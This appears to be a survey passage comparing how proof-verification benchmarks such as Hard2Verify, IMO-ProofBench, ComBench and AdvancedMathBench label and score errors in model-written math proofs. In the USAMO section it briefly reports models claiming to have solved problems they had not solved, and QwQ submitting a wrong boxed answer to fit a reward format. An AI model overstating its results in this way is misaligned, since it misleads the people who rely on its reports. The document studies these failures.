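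To match the labels for omissions, a verifier has to wait before marking an error. The plan in step 0 leaves out zero, but a later step could still cover it, so the verifier should mark the error only at step 4. It must also match each gap to the right claim. The restriction to integers belongs to step 2, and the missing zero to step 4. A verifier that rejects step 1 because that step covers only integers has identified the flaw but gets no credit for finding the first error.

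The two prompts that Pandit and colleagues gave to verifiers don't explain this convention or mention missing cases. One defines a step as correct if its content is correct and "logically consistent" with the problem and all earlier steps. The other lists mathematical errors, logical inconsistencies and inherited errors as the faults to look for. Read literally, the consistency requirement is weaker than the annotators' standard, because step 4 doesn't contradict anything before it. A capable model may apply the stricter standard anyway, but some disagreements over incomplete proofs could come from the prompts rather than from a verifier's weak mathematics.

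### Rejecting a proof and locating its flaw

The published percentages also show how often a verifier rejected a flawed solution and how often the first step it marked wrong was the labelled one. These figures come from runs in which the verifier was prompted to label every step.

| Model | Flawed solutions rejected (of 158) | First objection at the labelled step | First objection elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
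| GPT-5 | 148 | 107 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 143 | 81 | 62 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 131 | 82 | 49 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 126 | 81 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93 | 38 | 55 |

GPT-5 rejected 94% of the flawed solutions but located the first error in 68%. On the F1 measure that ProcessBench uses, it scored 89.5 for judging whole solutions and 75.7 for finding first errors. When it was prompted to find only the first error, its first-error score fell to 69.7. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, scored 37.3 on the same task on Hard2Verify. Weaker verifiers mostly failed by accepting nearly every step.

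The last column of the table combines several outcomes. A verifier may have raised a false alarm, missed the first error and caught a later one, or found the right omission but attached it to a different step. Pandit and colleagues don't break down their results by type of error, so we can't tell how often the last of these happened. The labels are public, so someone could count the solutions in which only the last step is marked incorrect. That count would be a rough upper limit on the number that fail only because the proof lacks a case, since a false last line produces the same pattern.

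Hard2Verify describes two gaps that the open verifier Seed-OSS-36B accepted. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 split a number into an integer m and a remainder but considered only odd m, and the annotators objected that it had ignored a case with even m. Both gaps were inside a particular step, so annotators had a step to mark. Pandit and colleagues call the acceptance of partial or poorly justified claims a recurring theme, though two selected examples can't show how common it is.

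Newer models do much better at finding the incorrect steps. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times on each Hard2Verify solution and counted a step as rejected if any run rejected it. A direct prompt and their method, which first rewrites the proof as self-contained modules, both caught around 90% of the incorrect steps, but their method raised 28% fewer false alarms.

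Barkallah and colleagues also warn that locating an error is only a proxy for identifying it. For a second benchmark, they collected 24 errors in proofs from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems. A verifier must quote the faulty passage and give the right reason it is faulty. One of these errors is a proof's unsupported assertion that a relation reverses. The label quotes the assertion, so the omission is again located where the proof makes its claim, but the assertion is also described as lacking an argument. Before looking for errors, the verifier also had to check whether the proof addressed the assigned problem, which could catch a proof that solves a different problem even if every step is valid.

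### Separating gaps from errors

A grader can also record what kind of problem it found. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) compares several prompts for judging proofs. One of them, GIMO, separates critical errors, which break the chain of reasoning, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) makes a related distinction between fatal and recoverable errors.

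After a critical error, the GIMO grader skips the steps that rely on it but must still check independent parts of the proof, such as other cases. After a justification gap, it assumes the step's conclusion is true and continues. In the toy example, it could report the jump from integers to all positive numbers as a gap, assume step 2 is true, and then find at step 4 that zero is missing. Hard2Verify's labels can't show that second gap. The GIMO grader must still quote a phrase for each problem, so it has to attach the missing zero to some part of the text.

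Another of the prompts, General Summary, is adapted from ProcessBench and has the grader stop at the first error. A third, OPC, gives only a minor penalty for missing an edge case that is easy to settle, so a proof that omits the case of zero could still pass, though it would fail under Hard2Verify's rules.

Mahdavi and colleagues tested the prompts on 204 proofs with human verdicts and took the majority of five judgments for each proof. Precision is the share of accepted proofs that were correct, and recall is the share of correct proofs that the grader accepted.

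| Prompt | Qwen3-30B precision | Qwen3-30B recall | GPT-OSS-120B precision | GPT-OSS-120B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Summary | 18.3% | 99.9% | 41.8% | 95.5% |
| OPC | 22.9% | 100.0% | 46.3% | 99.2% |
| GIMO | 57.6% | 87.1% | 94.1% | 45.1% |

With GIMO, GPT-OSS-120B accepted few bad proofs but rejected more than half of the good ones. GIMO separates gaps from errors, but it is also stricter in general, so this result doesn't show whether the separation makes a grader better or worse. Under GIMO, a proof passes only if every step is rigorously justified, so a gap leads to rejection just as a critical error does. The distinction appears in the grader's written report, which the researchers didn't score.

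Judging each step separately had a similar effect. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B divide proofs into steps, judge each one with the whole proof in view, and accept a proof only if every step passed. Compared with judging the whole proof at once, this raised precision from 73.6% to 89.4% on a different set of 429 proofs, but lowered recall from 78.5% to 36.4%. The researchers suggest that requiring every step to pass causes many false rejections.

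They also trained Qwen3-30B with reinforcement learning to match human verdicts on whole proofs. With the OPC prompt, its precision on the 204 proofs rose from 22.9% to 54.0%. But precision hardly changed on solutions to problems with numerical answers. The researchers suspect that the model mainly learned to detect flaws in style, such as missing justifications, and didn't get better at checking the mathematics. If they are right, a model can learn to detect some omissions from verdicts on whole proofs, without step labels.

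A strong grader can also miss plain errors. GPT-5 accepted 7 of 48 flawed proofs for two hard olympiad problems. In the example that Mahdavi and colleagues print, the mistake is a false one-to-one correspondence, which is easy to locate in the text.

### Tracing open steps to a few gaps

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) gives unsupported steps a separate status. An AI agent splits a proof into small deductions and marks each one as open. It then tries to write out the reasoning behind each step in detail, following the author's approach. A step becomes verified only if the agent can support every outside result it uses with a proof or a precise source. A step becomes flawed only if the agent can point to a specific problem, such as a false statement or an invalid inference, and not just because the agent failed to fill a gap. A second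 check can reverse a decision that a step is flawed.

The agent accepts a proof only if it verifies every step. It rejects the proof if it confirms a flaw or makes no progress in five attempts in a row. An unfilled gap therefore leads to rejection, as in Hard2Verify, but the record still shows that the agent found no false step.

Sun tested the agent on 21 proofs from First Proof problems. It rejected all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones. A simpler version used the same model and the same three statuses but kept no structured record of what each step relied on. It rejected 9 of the invalid proofs and accepted 9 of the valid ones, so both versions judged 18 of the 21 correctly. The sample is too small to show that the detailed record improves accuracy.

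The record helps explain why steps remain open. In one run on a valid proof in topology, the agent split an overly broad step into separate claims and found that the remaining open steps depended on two missing pieces of support. After filling those gaps, it could verify the five steps that relied on them. If the proof itself had contained the gaps, Hard2Verify's annotators would have marked all seven steps as incorrect, while a first-error label would have identified only one of the two gaps.

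The agent had rejected this proof in all three scored runs. The proof relies on an assumption that specialists take for granted, and the agent wouldn't add it without support. When Sun supplied the assumption and a sketch of the reference solution, the agent accepted the proof.

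## Olympiad marking: recording the kind of failure and scoring the whole proof

Judges at mathematical olympiads mark a whole proof, usually out of seven, by how much of the problem it solves. They can give zero to a proof that contains no false step, and they don't have to identify a particular line as wrong. Researchers have adopted this system for proofs written by language models, and some also record why each proof lost marks.

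### A first failure that keeps its type

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had eleven models attempt each of the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) four times. They tested the first models within hours of the problems' release in March and added others later. Two judges marked each proof independently.

The judges also recorded how proofs failed. They looked for the "first instance of incorrect or inadequately explained reasoning" and put it in one of four categories.

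| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Fallacies and unjustified leaps | Claude 3.7 proves a claim for one index, then uses it for all of them |
| Assumption | Unproved or false assumptions that undermine later steps | o3-mini tacitly assumes that a point lies outside a circle |
| Creativity | A fundamentally wrong strategy | o3-mini argues that Bob wins a game that Alice can always win |
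| Algebra or arithmetic | Critical miscalculations | DeepSeek-R1 gets 1,894,391 for a sum that equals 3,395,016 |

A wrong strategy isn't really an "instance" of reasoning, since it runs through the whole proof, but the judges still had to record it as a single first failure, just as they would a sign error. The "Creativity" category does preserve information that a step number loses. In the game problem, a first-error label could point to the claim that Bob wins, but it wouldn't show that the whole plan has to be abandoned. AdvancedMathBench also has a category for strategy errors.

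The definitions don't settle how to label a common case, in which a model follows a hopeless plan through several true steps and then jumps to the conclusion. The label could be "logic", because the jump is the first faulty reasoning, or "creativity", because the model only needed to jump when its plan failed. Logic errors were the most common type overall. Petrov and colleagues also noticed that a model often tried the same wrong strategy in all its attempts at a problem, so poor strategies may have caused some of the failures labelled "logic".

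Human contestants who fail usually know they haven't found a solution. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, except in two attempts where o3 conceded that it couldn't produce a rigorous solution. The judge can mark the line that makes such a claim, as with "QED" in PRM800K.

Google's Flash-Thinking came closer to a dead end on Problem 6, which requires a proof that people can share cupcakes in a certain way. It tried several graph and network-flow arguments, dropped each one, and wrote that more investigation was needed. It then gave "Yes" as its final answer instead of a proof.

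Problem 5 is to find all positive integers k with a certain property. Another model, QwQ, correctly concluded that these are the even ones, but then submitted the number 2 in a box, on the grounds that the problem required a boxed answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training methods that reward a model for a final answer in a box.

The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the eleven scored below 5%. Models improved quickly after that. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42. A year later, a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI to get full marks there (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Estado de Minas' *IA alcança humanos e gabarita Olimpíada Internacional de Matemática* (2026) described this as AI catching up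 with humans. GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 USAMO, according to Intelligibberish's *GPT-5.4 Scores 95% on USAMO 2026*.

### What a mark out of seven measures

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems that require a proof. Human graders can give any whole mark from 0 to 7, but the standard ratings are 7, 6, 1 and 0. The gap between 1 and 6 reflects olympiad practice, where most solutions are either essentially correct or far from correct.

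The instructions for the benchmark's automatic grader give the rules in detail. The table compares these rules with first-error labels on the strict reading, under which only false or invalid steps count as errors.

| Proof | Mark | First-error label |
|---|---|---|
| A false start, then a complete and correct proof | 7 | The first false line |
| A sound core argument with a small gap in its logic | 6 | The step with the gap |
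| Valid steps that include substantial progress listed in the problem's guidelines, but no full proof | 1 | −1 |
| True observations without substantial progress | 0 | −1 |
| A fundamentally flawed argument | 0 | The first false or invalid step |

A model loses no marks for an abandoned attempt if it then gives a complete proof, but a first-error label would treat the same solution as wrong.

The mark also reflects how much an omission matters. One problem asks for all strictly increasing functions g that take every real value and satisfy g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. In an example from Luong and colleagues, o3 tried functions of the form ax + b, found g(x) = 5x, and declared it the only solution. The answer is right, but o3 never considered functions of any other form. An annotator could mark only the last line as wrong, which would make the proof look nearly finished. Luong and colleagues expect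 the proof to get little or no credit at a competition, because ruling out other functions is most of the work.

### A proof made only of true remarks

Another IMO-ProofBench problem, adapted from the 1994 USAMO, starts with 101 numbered stones in a circle. Stone 101 is blue, the other odd-numbered stones are white, and the even-numbered stones are red. Each move repaints one stone red, white or blue, and neighbouring stones must never have the same colour. The task is to prove that no sequence of moves ends with red and white swapped and stone 101 again the only blue stone.

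Suppose a model writes this:

0. At the start there are 50 red stones, 50 white stones and one blue stone.
1. The target state has the same number of stones of each colour.
2. The target state is the mirror image of the starting state, with stone 101 on the axis.
3. Stone 101 can't be the first to change colour, because one of its neighbours is red and the other is white.
4. Every move is reversible, because one can repaint the stone in its old colour.

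All five remarks are true, so the first-error label on the strict reading is −1. Under the general marking rules, the proof gets 0 points because the remarks are initial observations, and none of them rules out a long sequence of moves that ends in the target state.

If the model adds "So the target state is unreachable", the label becomes 5, because this conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the remarks. The mark is still 0. LeanPRM's convention would put an error on the last step with or without this sentence.

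The proof lacks a quantity that no move can change. One such quantity is the number of places, going round the circle in order, where a blue stone comes just before a white one, minus the number where a white stone comes just before a blue one. A stone that changes colour must differ from both neighbours before and after the move, so with only three colours, the two neighbours must have the same colour. Any blue-white boundary on one side of the stone then has a matching white-blue boundary on the other, so the stone adds nothing to the difference before or after the move. The difference therefore never changes. It is 1 at the start and −1 in the target state, so the target is unreachable.

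None of the models that Luong and colleagues tested in 2025 found a relevant invariant. The model could have introduced the invariant before or after any of the five remarks, so the omission has no natural position among them. An olympiad judge only has to notice that the idea is missing.

The mark can still depend on what a problem's guidelines list as progress, because those guidelines take precedence over the general rules. If they listed the fact that a stone can change colour only when its neighbours match, a model that proved this and stopped would get 1 point. A mark of 0 doesn't show what went wrong, since a proof full of false claims gets the same mark as the five true remarks.

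### Why proofs lose marks

In *ComBench*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) recorded both a mark and a reason for it. They collected 100 olympiad-level problems in combinatorics, which deals with counting, arrangements, graphs and games, and had ten models each write four solutions to every problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the 4,000 proofs using guidelines for each problem, and 2,945 got less than full marks or could not be scored.

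| Primary reason | Share | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Missing core mechanism | 41.2% | 1,213 |
| Wrong mathematical target | 20.0% | 588 |
| Format fault or no score | 11.0% | 324 |
| Reliance on a false or unsupported claim | 9.8% | 290 |
| Mistake in a proof by induction | 6.9% | 202 |
| Key step asserted without justification | 4.9% | 144 |
| Missing cases | 3.9% | 114 |
| Other mathematical errors | 2.4% | 70 |

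A proof lacks the core mechanism if it misses the central idea, such as an invariant, a one-to-one correspondence or a principle for constructing the required object. The definitions give the example of a solution that contains local observations but not the invariant that controls the process. The five remarks about the stones fit this description exactly.

"Wrong mathematical target" covers proofs that solve a different problem, optimise the wrong quantity or use an incorrect final value. The last group includes some ordinary wrong answers, so the 20.0% figure doesn't measure how often models correctly proved something other than what the problem asked for. Some proof-writing systems also alter the problem statement.

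Each proof got one primary reason for failure, although it could have several secondary ones. If a model misses the invariant and covers the gap with a false lemma, the table shows only one of those faults. The 41.2% therefore includes proofs with false steps, and ComBench doesn't report how many had none. The most common diagnosis was still a missing idea, which a step number can't record.

The categories also overlap. ComBench uses "insufficient mathematical progress" for solutions that restate the problem or make weak observations, and "proof closure gap" for solutions that make real progress but don't finish. Both were so rare that the researchers merged them into "other". An annotator could easily have put some of the proofs without a core mechanism under insufficient progress instead. The researchers checked 50 of the automatic marks by hand, but not the reasons recorded for them. They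 accepted 45 marks, had minor disagreements with four and rejected one.

Missing ideas were also the main problem for the strongest models. GPT-5.5 lost marks on 174 of its 400 proofs, and 85 of those (49%) lacked the core mechanism. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost marks on 203 proofs, and 120 of those (59%) lacked it. Newer models have since come out, so these failure rates are probably too high for the current best systems.

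Half of the problems in ComBench have a second test for omissions. The model must write out the object that its proof relies on, such as a colouring or a table, and a program checks it. If the object fails, a mark of 7 drops to 6 and a mark of 6 drops to 1. In one solution, GPT-5.5 proved a lower bound for the number of certain paths on a numbered board. It then asserted that a "standard zig-zag deletion pattern" achieves the bound, without specifying the pattern. The judge gave 6 points, but GPT-5.5 got no credit for the construction, so the combined score was 1. This test can detect an omission without assigning it to a particular place in the proof, because the program checks the required object directly.

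### How automatic graders misjudge a missing idea

When a proof has no false steps, a grader has to judge how far it has got, which is hard for automatic graders. When Luong and colleagues compared automatic and human marks for 840 solutions, most disagreements were between "incorrect" and "partial", that is, over whether a solution contained substantial progress or only remarks that earn nothing.

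Early model graders were far too generous. Petrov and colleagues gave o3-mini a marking scheme and a verified solution for each USAMO problem. It gave its own proofs 19.5 points out of 42, while human judges had given them 0.9.

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, built a better grader, ProofGrader, and studied its mistakes. They tested it on 435 proofs that three models wrote and experts marked out of seven. Their dataset, ProofBench, is separate from IMO-ProofBench. ProofGrader runs o3 five times with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and takes the median mark.

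Each marking scheme lists achievements that earn points, arguments that earn none, and deductions. The instructions for writing a scheme include dead ends among the arguments that earn none. In the scheme for a USAMO problem about polynomials, a proof that stops after a particular counting argument can earn at most 3 points. An unfinished proof thus gets a mark that reflects how far it went, even if every line is correct.

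ProofGrader's marks differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average. They were more than one point too high on 10.8% of the proofs and more than one point too low on 12.2%. Ma and colleagues read 50 of the worst cases and found that ProofGrader sometimes scored a gap that destroyed the whole method as a minor omission. One proof by DeepSeek-R1 used the false claim that a certain expression is never negative to reduce the problem to a simpler one. The reduction therefore fails, but ProofGrader tended to score such claims as merely lacking justification and to give partial credit. A first-error label would have worked well here because the proof contains a false line to mark. ProofGrader misjudged how much of the proof depended on that line.

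In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro built an elaborate argument but omitted a necessary step, checking that certain paths don't cross. ProofGrader tended to reward such polished frameworks without checking the conditions that make them valid. It also gave high marks to proofs structured like the marking scheme, with all the expected lemmas and sections, even when the central claim was false.

ProofGrader marked some solutions too low because it penalised abandoned attempts. DeepSeek-R1 began one solution with incorrect equations, started again and gave a valid proof. The experts marked the final argument, but ProofGrader gave heavy weight to the early errors.

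The reference solution and marking scheme mattered most for weak proofs. Without them, o3 scored proofs an average of 1.7 points too high when experts had given them 0 to 2 points. It also scored proofs too high on problems it couldn't solve itself. On one Putnam problem, it gave a proof 7 points without this material and 1 point with it. Ma and colleagues suggest that a grader without a reference can't easily tell how much progress a proof has made. The annotators of ProcessBench had a similar difficulty when they didn't know how to solve a problem.

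Ma and colleagues also used ProofGrader to choose the best of 16 proofs by o3 for each of 29 problems. The chosen proofs averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for those chosen by a grader that only marked proofs correct or incorrect. The best available proofs averaged 4.62. Ma and colleagues attribute ProofGrader's higher average to its finer scale, because a binary grader can't rank two proofs it marks correct.

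## AdvancedMathBench: separating fatal errors from local slips

A team at Shanghai AI Laboratory published AdvancedMathBench, a benchmark for university-level proofs, in July 2026. It records both where an error is and how serious it is, while first-error labels give only the position and olympiad marks reflect only the seriousness. The benchmark's annotators give the position of the first error that makes a proof fail and list earlier, repairable slips separately.

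AdvancedMathBench has two parts. ProverBench tests how well models write proofs. It has 200 undergraduate problems and 45 from doctoral qualifying exams, in subjects such as probability, analysis, algebra and graph theory. VerifierBench tests how well models judge proofs, using 888 model-written proofs that experts annotated.

The team also trained a verifier to grade the proofs that models write for ProverBench. It checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every check. By this standard, the best model was GPT-5.5-xhigh (GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting), which proved 64.5% of the undergraduate problems and 48.9% of the doctoral ones. Stronger models have come out since.

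### Two kinds of error in one proof

AdvancedMathBench rejected labels that record only the first error, because the earliest slip in a proof is often not what makes it fail. Annotators had to read the whole proof and record every relevant problem up to the first fatal error.

A fatal error breaks the overall chain of reasoning or keeps the proof from establishing its conclusion. Examples are proving only one direction of an equivalence and treating a necessary condition as sufficient. A recoverable error is a local one, such as a notation slip or a minor algebraic mistake, that a small correction or an added justification would fix without changing the main strategy.

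For each proof, annotators give the step number of the first fatal error and the step numbers of any recoverable errors before it, writing −1 if there are none. They also write a comment explaining which parts of the proof work, which fail and why. They don't have to list errors after the fatal one, because the argument has already failed by that point.

Suppose the problem is to prove that an integer n is divisible by 6 if and only if n² is divisible by 6. A model writes this:

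0. Suppose first that n is divisible by 6.
1. Then n = 6k for some integer k.
2. So n² = 6k².
3. This equals 36k², or 6 × 6k².
4. So n² is divisible by 6.
5. Now suppose instead that n² is divisible by 6.
6. By step 4, a number divisible by 6 has a square divisible by 6.
7. So n is divisible by 6, and the proof is complete.

Step 2 should have (6k)². The missing brackets make it false as written, but step 3 continues from the intended expression, so the slip doesn't affect the rest of the proof. The proof fails at step 7, which assumes the converse of the statement in step 6. The same argument would show that a number is divisible by 4 whenever its square is, but 2² is divisible by 4 and 2 isn't.

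The table compares first-error labels with AdvancedMathBench's labels for four versions of this proof. In the last two, the model replaces step 6 with a valid argument that 2 and 3 both divide n because they are primes that divide n².

| Version of the proof | First incorrect step | First fatal error | Recoverable errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Brackets restored | 7 | 7 | −1 |
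| Brackets missing, second half valid | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Brackets restored, second half valid | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The first and third versions have the same first incorrect step, although the first fails to prove half of the claim and the third only needs a pair of brackets. A verifier trained only on the first-error label would get the same signal from both.

A scheme can also avoid this problem by ignoring slips. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier first-error scheme from the same laboratory, did this. Its annotators did not mark "flawed but tolerable" steps, which came before the first definite error and needed only two or three sentences to correct. The labels for the four versions would then be 7, 7, −1 and −1, which separates the failed proofs from the sound ones but loses the slip at step 2. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), published a month after AdvancedMathBench,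 also kept a single index. It defines the first error as the earliest step that makes the proof "mathematically unreliable", which leaves annotators to decide whether a slip is serious enough to count.

AdvancedMathBench labels the slip a recoverable error, but when it scores verifiers, it counts a proof as correct only if it has no fatal or recoverable errors. A verifier that accepts the third version of the proof therefore gets the verdict wrong. The overall verdict puts a slip in the same class as a failed argument, although the detailed labels separate them.

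### Which step gets the fatal error

Annotators still have to give a fatal error a step number. This is easy when a particular inference fails, as in step 7, and harder when the flaw belongs to the whole proof. The annotation protocol doesn't specify which step to mark for an omission or a wrong objective. It has annotators flag a case for discussion if they can't decide whether an issue is fatal, recoverable or not an error, but this rule only covers how serious an issue is.

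One annotated proof is meant to show that, among smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. It shows that any curve with the shortest perimeter must be a circle, then concludes at step 9 that the circle is the shortest. But it never proves that a shortest curve exists, so it establishes only a necessary condition. The experts marked this omission as the fatal error, at step 9, and listed a mix-up over a sign convention at step 5 as recoverable.

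The missing proof of existence could have gone anywhere before step 9. The experts chose the step that relies on it, which matches Hard2Verify's rule that an omission belongs to the claim whose proof is incomplete. One example doesn't show that all annotators followed this convention.

Annotators have more room to disagree about other omissions. If the divisibility proof stopped after step 4, it would prove only one direction, which the protocol lists as a fatal error. Every remaining step except the one with missing brackets would be true. An annotator could mark step 4 because it is the last line, or step 0 because it opens a proof that never covers the other direction.

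A misreading of the problem can be just as hard to assign to a step. In one of the team's examples, the model replaces the condition |x| > M with x > M, which leaves out large negative values of x. An annotator can mark the new condition if the model writes it down, but otherwise the choice of step is partly arbitrary.

The annotation interface may also have influenced which step annotators marked as the first error. It showed them assessments by models, including predictions of that step. The team told annotators not to trust these by default and to rely on their own judgement, but a predicted step could still sway an expert who considers two steps equally reasonable.

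Because some errors span several steps, Wu and colleagues accepted an error label if at least two of the three experts judging a solution placed the error within a two-step window. During training, a verifier that correctly rejected a solution always earned some reward, but it earned less the further its chosen step was from the labelled one.

Their results also show how much requiring an exact match can lower a score. Without seeing reference answers, gpt-oss-120b judged 84.7% of ProcessBench solutions correctly when it had to name the exact step, 90.4% when a neighbouring step also counted, and 96.2% when it only had to decide whether the solution contained an error. Nearly half of the gap between 84.7% and 96.2% therefore came from answers that were one step off.

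### Wrong objectives and wrong routes

AdvancedMathBench sorts proof failures into ten types in four groups. Strategy-level errors are mistakes about the objective. Assumption errors are unsupported premises and theorems used outside their conditions. Reasoning errors include unjustified leaps, circular arguments, false facts and miscalculations. Structural errors are missing cases or derivations and references to the wrong earlier step.

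The table applies these groups to two models in two roles. As provers, the models wrote proofs that failed on ProverBench. As verifiers, they accepted VerifierBench proofs in which experts had marked an error. The team trained its own verifier from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, the weaker of the two models.

| Error group | GPT-5.5-xhigh's 94 failed proofs | Intern-S2's 177 failed proofs | 112 flawed proofs GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted | 251 flawed proofs Intern-S2 accepted |
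|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy-level | 43.6% | 27.1% | 9.8% | 13.5% |
| Assumption | 12.8% | 9.6% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Reasoning | 27.7% | 45.8% | 66.1% | 60.6% |
| Structural | 2.1% | 10.2% | 22.3% | 23.5% |
| Other | 13.8% | 7.3% | 0.9% | 0.4% |

Strategy-level errors were the most common reason GPT-5.5-xhigh's proofs failed, accounting for 41 of them. In 27 of the 41, it misjudged whether the statement was true or which direction it had to prove. In the paper's example of this type, a model declares a true proposition false and tries to build a counterexample. In the other 14, GPT-5.5-xhigh misread the problem. The weaker model more often had the right objective but made a mistake in the reasoning, most often an unjustified leap.

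An annotator can mark the statement where a model declares a true proposition false, but if the model misreads the problem, there may be no false step to mark.

The "strategy-level" category is also narrower than its name suggests. It covers proofs that pursue the wrong objective, but not those that pursue the right one with an approach that can't work. AdvancedMathBench defines reasoning errors as faults in a proof whose overall strategy is plausible, so a proof with an unworkable approach has no obvious place in either category. An annotator might classify it by the unjustified leap that ends it, as an incomplete argument, or under "other". The 43.6% therefore doesn't measure how often GPT-5.5-xhigh chose an approach that couldn't work. ComBench, by Zhang and colleagues, does have a category for proofs that lack the central idea.

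The shares for failed proofs also depend on the automatic verifier, which determined what counted as a failure. The 94 failures are the problems, out of 245, for which it did not accept GPT-5.5-xhigh's proof. If the verifier missed a subtle leap, that proof is missing from the table. On a separate set of 94 annotated proofs, the verifier rejected 85.0% of the flawed ones and accepted 79.4% of the correct ones, so some of the recorded failures could be sound proofs.

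### Why the missed errors don't give detection rates

Reasoning and structural errors account for 88% of the flawed proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted as a verifier and 84% of those that Intern-S2 accepted. Unjustified leaps were the most common type, with 51 cases for GPT-5.5-xhigh and 100 for Intern-S2, and incomplete arguments accounted for another 14 and 45. Some of the accepted proofs may have had only recoverable errors, since any annotated error makes a proof count as flawed. For example, GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted 11 proofs because it missed a wrong internal reference, which need not affect the mathematics.

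Strategy-level errors make up only 9.8% of the flawed proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted, so it may seem good at detecting them. But a small share of the misses can also mean that few proofs contained such errors in the first place. The miss rate for a type of error is

number of accepted proofs with that error / number of all proofs with that error

The published analysis reports that GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted 11 proofs with strategy-level errors, but not how many such proofs VerifierBench contains. The model accepted 112 flawed proofs in total and rejected 73.3% of all flawed proofs, which implies that the benchmark has about 420 of them. If 22 of these had strategy-level errors, the model missed half of those errors, but if 220 did, it missed 5%.

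GPT-5.5-xhigh missed 26.7% of the flawed proofs in VerifierBench, including 11 with strategy-level errors. It is better than usual at detecting strategy-level errors only if VerifierBench contains more than about 41 of them, or 9.8% of the flawed proofs. It may well contain more. If they are as common there as among either model's failed ProverBench proofs, there are between 114 and 183 of them, and GPT-5.5-xhigh missed only 6% to 10%. But those failures come from two particular models, and the mix in VerifierBench could be quite different.

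The numbers are better suited to comparing the two verifiers, because both judged the same proofs. Intern-S2 accepted about three times as many proofs with strategy-level errors as GPT-5.5-xhigh did (34 against 11), but only about twice as many with reasoning errors (152 against 74). GPT-5.5-xhigh's advantage was therefore proportionally larger for strategy-level errors, although neither model's detection rate is known. All 11 strategy-level errors that GPT-5.5-xhigh missed were misreadings of the problem, and none was a wrong judgement about whether the statement was true.

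GPT-5.5-xhigh's other mistakes came from being too strict. It rejected 95 proofs that the experts considered correct, compared with 17 for Intern-S2. In 94 of the 95, the reason was an omitted routine step or some other harmless feature. In the team's example, a verifier rejects a valid stability argument because the proof uses a standard approximation without deriving it.

### Checking the reason as well as the verdict

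A verifier can reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason. To detect this, AdvancedMathBench uses a meta-verifier, a language model that compares the verifier's report with the expert annotations without judging the proof again. A reported error counts as a match only if the verifier identifies the right step, gives essentially the same reason as the experts, and bases the error on the text of the proof.

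The meta-verifier then gives the report one of four grades. For the divisibility proof above, whose fatal error is at step 7 and whose recoverable error is at step 2, the rules would work like this:

| Errors the verifier reports | Grade |
|---|---|
| Missing brackets at step 2; implication used backwards at step 7 | Exact match |
| Implication used backwards at step 7 | Basic match |
| Missing brackets at step 2 | Poor match |
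| Step 7 ignores negative numbers | Poor match |
| Implication used backwards at step 6 | Poor match |
| None | Wrong verdict |

All but the last of these reports correctly reject the proof. The report about negative numbers also identifies the right step, so a test that checks only the step number would give it full credit. Barkallah and colleagues also require the correct reason in their test on research proofs. They likewise use a language model to match the reported errors to those that referees found.

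Checking the reasons lowered the score for rejecting flawed proofs by an average of 12.3 percentage points across the eleven models tested. The table gives results for five of them.

| Model | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Score for flawed proofs after checking reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
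| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted most flawed proofs, but when it rejected one, its reason usually agreed with the experts'. Its score fell by 2.9 points. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected nearly twice as many flawed proofs but lost 18.2 points, so a good part of its apparent advantage came from rejections that the annotations didn't fully support. It still scored much higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on flawed proofs.

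A verifier can understand the proof and still contribute to the drop. The report that puts the backwards implication at step 6 identifies the right fault, but it gets the same grade as a report that finds only the missing brackets. An omission may have several reasonable positions, so some of the lost points could come from disagreements about where it occurs. The paper doesn't separate mismatched steps from mismatched reasons.

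The team also used the meta-verifier's grades as rewards for training its own verifier. On the 94 held-out proofs, a version rewarded only for correct verdicts rejected 67.3% of the flawed proofs. A version that also had to give matching reasons rejected 72.1% and accepted about the same share of correct proofs. With so few proofs, this difference is only a handful of verdicts. Adding more annotated proofs then made the verifier reject too many correct ones, because the new examples were mostly flawed. Adding verified correct proofs to the training data fixed this and produced the largest improvement of any change. The share of correct proofs accepted rose from 56.8% to 81.4%, while the share of flawed proofs rejected fell slightly, from 79.8% to 77.0%.

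## Physics solutions: marking only false claims, and finding a step to blame

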